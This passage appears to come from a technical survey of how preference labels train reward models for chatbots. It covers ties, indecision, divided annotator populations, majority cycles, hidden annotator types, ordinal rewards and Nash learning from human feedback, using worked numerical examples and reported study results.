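Cycles are harder to measure because most answers appear in only one comparison. A good test would ask one annotator to compare all three pairs among three answers, on separate occasions and more than once. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports cycle rates from 4.7 per cent for GPT-4o to 15.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5, but these are for language models acting as judges and are weak evidence about people.

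### How a forced label hides indecision

Suppose annotators can't choose between a long, careful answer A and a short, direct answer B, so they pick each half the time. Someone then corrects a mistake in A to make A+. Annotators prefer A+ to A 95 per cent of the time, but still can't choose between A+ and B.

If annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives A+, B and A scores of about 0.66, 0 and −0.66. It predicts that A+ beats B 66 per cent of the time, although annotators are evenly split, and that A+ beats A only 79 per cent of the time. Because the model treats indecision as near-equality, it predicts a preference for A+ over B that annotators don't have and understates the value of the correction.

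### What a tie option adds

Two standard extensions of the Bradley–Terry model let people answer "tie". Write d for u(A) − u(B) and σ for the logistic function. In the model that P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper published in 1967, a person names an answer only if it seems better by more than a threshold η, so

P(A) = σ(d − η) and P(B) = σ(−d − η),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. This is Luce's threshold with random variation added. In the statistician Roger Davidson's model of 1970, the probabilities of A, B and a tie are in the proportions e^(d/2) : e^(−d/2) : ν, where ν is larger for people who call more ties.

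Suppose 45 per cent of annotators choose A, 25 per cent choose B and 30 per cent call a tie. If those who call a tie would toss a coin when forced to choose, the split would be 60 to 40 in favour of A.

| Treatment of the ties | Estimated d |
|---|---|
| Forced choice, with ties split evenly | 0.41 |
| Rao–Kupper | 0.45 |
| Davidson | 0.59 |

The estimates differ by almost half for the same annotators. One pair of answers can't show which model is right, but several pairs can, because each pair now gives two percentages instead of one, while the whole dataset adds only one unknown, η or ν. Davidson's model implies that the tie rate squared, divided by the product of the two win rates, is the same for every pair. Here it is 0.30² / (0.45 × 0.25) = 0.8. If another pair gets 25 per cent for each answer and 50 per cent ties, the figure is 4, so the model is wrong and something other than closeness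 in reward is producing ties.

Indecision is one possible cause of a tie. In both models, ties are most likely when the two rewards are equal, so every tie counts as a sign of near-indifference. Slightly improving one answer would help distinguish indecision from near-indifference, but annotators rarely see such an edited version.

Votes comparing language models give some evidence that draws don't mean equality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examines three datasets in which people compared answers from two models, and 30 to 40 per cent of the votes were draws. Rating systems usually move two models' ratings closer together after a draw. Leaving the ratings unchanged after draws improved predictions of later results by 1 to 3 per cent. The gain is small, but if draws were good evidence of equal quality, ignoring them should have made predictions worse. Some draws probably happen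 because the question is easy, since two models of very different ability can both add 2 and 2.

*TODO* (2024) points out that the usual form of Direct Preference Optimization doesn't allow ties, and proposes a version that does. Any such version still has to assume what a tie means. Training that pushes the scores of tied answers together treats undecided annotators as if they were indifferent.

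Labels such as "slightly better" and "much better" can indicate the size of the utility gap between two options. If A is much better than B, and B is slightly better than C, the gap between A and B is presumably larger than the gap between B and C. This places B below the halfway point between A and C, which no forced choice among the three could show. According to *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), the HelpSteer2-Preference project used such labels to require a larger score difference for stronger preferences and to give those preferences more weight in the loss. Both methods must assign numbers to the labels, and they work best if annotators use "much" in the same way.

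### A wavering person or a divided population

If answer A wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with B, every annotator may slightly prefer A, or 60 per cent may always prefer A and 40 per cent always prefer B. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which kinds of label can distinguish these cases. They also consider annotators who have no preference and choose at random. The table shows three populations that produce the same 60–40 split.

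| Population | Two annotators disagree | One annotator gives different answers when asked twice | Choose neither if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone names A 60% of the time | 48% | 48% | 0% |
| 60% always name A, 40% always name B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% always name A, 80% toss a coin | 48% | 40% | 80% |

The company can't distinguish these populations using anonymous forced labels, however many it collects. The reward model scores A 0.41 above B in all three. Saravanan and colleagues prove that asking the same annotators twice reveals how much of the disagreement persists. If A counts as 1 and B as −1, the variance between annotators' average answers is twice the difference between the first two percentages, which gives 0, 0.96 and 0.16 for the three populations. A "neither" option reveals how many people have no strict preference. Determining both quantities requires both kinds of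 question.

If annotators are wavering, a company can average their answers. If they want different things, it can train different chatbots for them. If they are undecided, it can ask the user what they want. In simulations by Saravanan and colleagues, a rule that used only forced labels chose among these three actions little better than chance.

Their method assumes that annotators don't remember their first answer and that undecided annotators choose either option with equal probability. It also puts ties, refusals and indecision in one category, so it can't distinguish indifference from indecision. To guarantee the right response for one pair 95 per cent of the time, when each quantity is at least 0.1 from the point where the response changes, their formulas require about 61,000 ordinary labels, 15,000 repeated comparisons and 1,000 labels with a "neither" option. These figures are conservative.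 In their simulations, 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each of the other two kinds were enough, but a pair normally gets only one or a few labels.

Some disagreements look like persistent differences in taste. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) sorts examples from two datasets by the cause of disagreement, and finds that annotators often disagree about how long an answer should be, how to format it, and whether and how a chatbot should refuse a request. But the researchers inferred these causes by reading the examples, and an annotator who preferred the longer answer one day might still prefer the shorter one another day.

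### When majorities cycle

A divided population can produce a cycle in the same way as one person whose ranking changes from day to day. If three annotators rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB from best to worst, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, which is known as Condorcet's paradox. If the annotators compare all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry model gives all three answers the same score, although every annotator has a clear favourite.

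If each annotator's ranking is equally likely to be any of the six possible orders, three annotators produce such a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or about 6 per cent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, with random rankings, a cycle among some of the answers becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. Real annotators agree much more than random ones, so these results don't show that cycles are common in practice. A cycle in pooled labels is poor evidence that any annotator is inconsistent. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) makes a similar point about a single language model, whose cycles can come from a mixture of consistent rankings.

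Pooling annotators' labels can mislead even when it produces no cycle. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), 90 per cent of people give one answer a reward of 0.5 and another a reward of 1. The other 10 per cent also give the first answer 0.5, but they find the second offensive and give it −10. If everyone chooses according to the Bradley–Terry model, the second answer wins 56 per cent of the time, so a reward model scores it higher. Its average reward is −0.1, against 0.5 for the first answer. The 10 per cent already reject the second answer almost every time, so their labels would be almost the same if they gave it −5.

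*The Sign Estimator* says this gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little, and proposes a different way to combine the labels. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, point out that it isn't even clear that the usual methods satisfy users on average. Averaging also assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. The Bradley–Terry model supplies a common unit only by assuming that everyone's choices vary equally. If some people choose more consistently than others without caring more, the model will still assign them stronger preferences.

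### Finding hidden types of annotator

A company could train a separate reward model for each group of annotators if it knew each annotator's group. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) asks whether the labels alone can reveal the groups. In its model, an answer has known features, such as length and politeness, and each annotator has a weight for each feature. An annotator's reward for an answer is the sum of each feature times its weight, and choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Each annotator compares only one pair, but there are infinitely many annotators.

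Even with this much data, the weights aren't identified. Suppose half the annotators have certain weights and the other half have the exact opposite. If the first half prefers one answer by d, the second half prefers the other by d, and A's share of the choices is

½σ(d) + ½σ(−d) = ½.

Every pair of answers therefore splits evenly, whether the annotators hold strong opposing views or have no views at all.

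Asking each annotator to choose the best of three answers removes this ambiguity. Suppose length is the only feature, and the three answers have lengths 0, 1 and 2. The table shows how often annotators choose each answer when half of them have the stated positive weight on length and half have the negative of that weight.

| Weights on length | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |
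| 1 and −1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| 0 for everyone | 33% | 33% | 33% |

All three populations split 50–50 on every pair. When choosing among three answers, people who care about length rarely choose the medium one, and they choose it less often the more they care.

The general result comes from a theorem that Fox and colleagues proved in 2012. It says that choices from three or more options identify the whole distribution of weights if four conditions hold:

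- Reward is linear in known features, and choices have logistic noise.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the averages of the weights' powers determine their distribution.
- The features of the answers can vary continuously around zero.
- An annotator's weights are unrelated to which answers they see.

The third condition is demanding for coarse options because it requires answers with any small amount more or less of each feature, and real answers don't cover such a complete range. The theorem also relies partly on the noise being logistic, so it still requires assuming a link function.

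Raheja and Pochhi overstate the result when they report that it shows rankings of three or more answers are necessary. Chidambaram and colleagues also prove that pairs are enough if the company knows one annotator's choice probabilities for enough varied pairs. This requires at least as many pairs as features, which may number in the thousands for a realistic reward model, and the company has to ask about each pair repeatedly to estimate its probability. Companies that already ask annotators to rank several answers have some of the information they need, but they lose it if their training program splits each ranking into pairs without recording that the pairs came from the same person.

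Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Each person made one choice. The training program repeatedly estimated each person's personality and trained a language model for each personality.

| Training method | Personality 1 | Its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
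| Separate models, choices from two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Separate models, choices from three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, types known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The figures show the share of held-back choices that each personality's best model predicted correctly. Adding a third option improved accuracy for the two opposite personalities, but it stayed well below what the program achieved when it knew the types. The third group did slightly worse. The theorem describes what unlimited data could reveal, and this test had far less data.

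If a company has to give everyone the same chatbot, it must also decide whose preferences to favour. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest minimising the largest loss any group suffers relative to a chatbot trained for that group alone. On simulated answers based on opinion polls from four countries, this reduced the largest loss from 3.18 to 1.73. Their rule lowers average reward somewhat, and because it compares losses between groups, it too assumes a common unit of reward.

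### Strength from other signals

Another approach keeps a single utility function but adds information about how strong each preference is. Kaufmann and colleagues tested ResponseRank on a dataset in which four annotators had judged each pair of answers. They treated agreement as a sign of a strong preference, and trained the reward model to give larger score differences to pairs with more agreement. Its accuracy on RewardBench 2, a common test of reward models, was 3.0 percentage points higher than with Bradley–Terry training. It also matched the Bradley–Terry model with about 30 per cent fewer pairs.

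The other signals worked less well. Training on annotators' statements of whether a preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Response times didn't help, possibly because the annotators also had to answer other questions about each pair. Kaufmann and colleagues discarded ties and didn't test whether the better reward models led to better chatbots.

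Agreement is a doubtful measure of how strongly anyone feels. Four people may all prefer the answer without a spelling mistake, even though the difference is trivial. If two people want a blunt answer and two want a gentle one, they disagree, but all four may feel strongly. ResponseRank would assign the larger gap to the pair of answers that differ by a spelling mistake. The extra accuracy shows that agreement helps predict which answer people prefer, but not that the gaps measure how strongly anyone prefers it.

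### A range of scores for each answer

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces each answer's single score with a probability for each rating on a fixed scale. The chance that answer A beats answer B is the chance that a rating drawn from A's distribution is higher than one drawn independently from B's. The distribution for an answer that some annotators love and others hate can peak at both a high rating and a low one.

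The paper reports accuracy gains of 2.9 to 7.4 per cent over earlier reward models. A version with 32 billion parameters averaged 74.2 per cent on four tests, compared with 71.3 per cent for GPT-4o, the best of the earlier models listed. But on one of the tests it scored 63.9 per cent, below the 68.3 per cent scored by an ordinary Bradley–Terry model of similar size. The models started from different language models, so the new kind of score may not explain all of the difference.

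Separate distributions also omit who gave which rating. Suppose half the annotators rate A at 5 and B at 1, and the other half do the reverse. The ratings for each answer then peak at 1 and 5. They would peak in the same places if half the annotators were generous and rated both answers 5, and the other half were harsh and rated both 1. Everyone has a strong preference in the first case, and nobody has one in the second. A company that knew both distributions exactly still couldn't tell whether its users were divided over these answers.

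### Doing without a utility function

The most radical remedy is to drop scores altogether. A pairwise preference model takes two answers as input and estimates how often people would choose the first. It can represent cyclic preferences because its estimates need not come from differences between scores.

A company then needs another way to define the best chatbot. Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game in which two chatbots compete to write the preferred answer. As Raheja and Pochhi define it, the solution is a chatbot whose answers beat those of any other chatbot at least half the time, on average.

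For the three annotators with cyclic majorities, the solution gives each answer a third of the time. If A beats B 70 per cent of the time, B beats C 70 per cent and C beats A 60 per cent, it gives A with probability 0.4, B with 0.2 and C with 0.4. This lottery is the same kind as in Fishburn's theory, and it ties with each of the three answers. If the company knows the win rates for all the pairs, the solution depends only on those rates, whereas Bradley–Terry scores also depend on how often annotators compare each pair.

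Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, write that methods of this kind "consistently outperform" scalar rewards in short interactions, citing four earlier studies. They extend the approach to long series of decisions and prove that, under standard conditions, some best strategy depends only on the current situation. A computer can find such a strategy in time polynomial in the number of situations and actions, as it can for ordinary rewards. They also tested an approximate version on 13 problems.

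A chatbot that follows the solution to a cycle gives different answers to the same question, which may annoy users who expect consistency. The approach also can't measure how good a single answer is, since the model only compares answers. It doesn't solve the problem of indecision either, because Colaço Carr and colleagues treat an even split as "no preference (or, indifference)", so an undecided population looks the same as an indifferent or evenly divided one.

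Nash learning doesn't protect minorities either. If one answer beats every other more than half the time, Nash learning always gives that answer, unless the company adds a penalty for departing from the starting model. The answer that offends 10 per cent of people wins 56 per cent of its comparisons, so Nash learning would choose it every time. In a population split 60 to 40, the 40 per cent would never get the answer they prefer.
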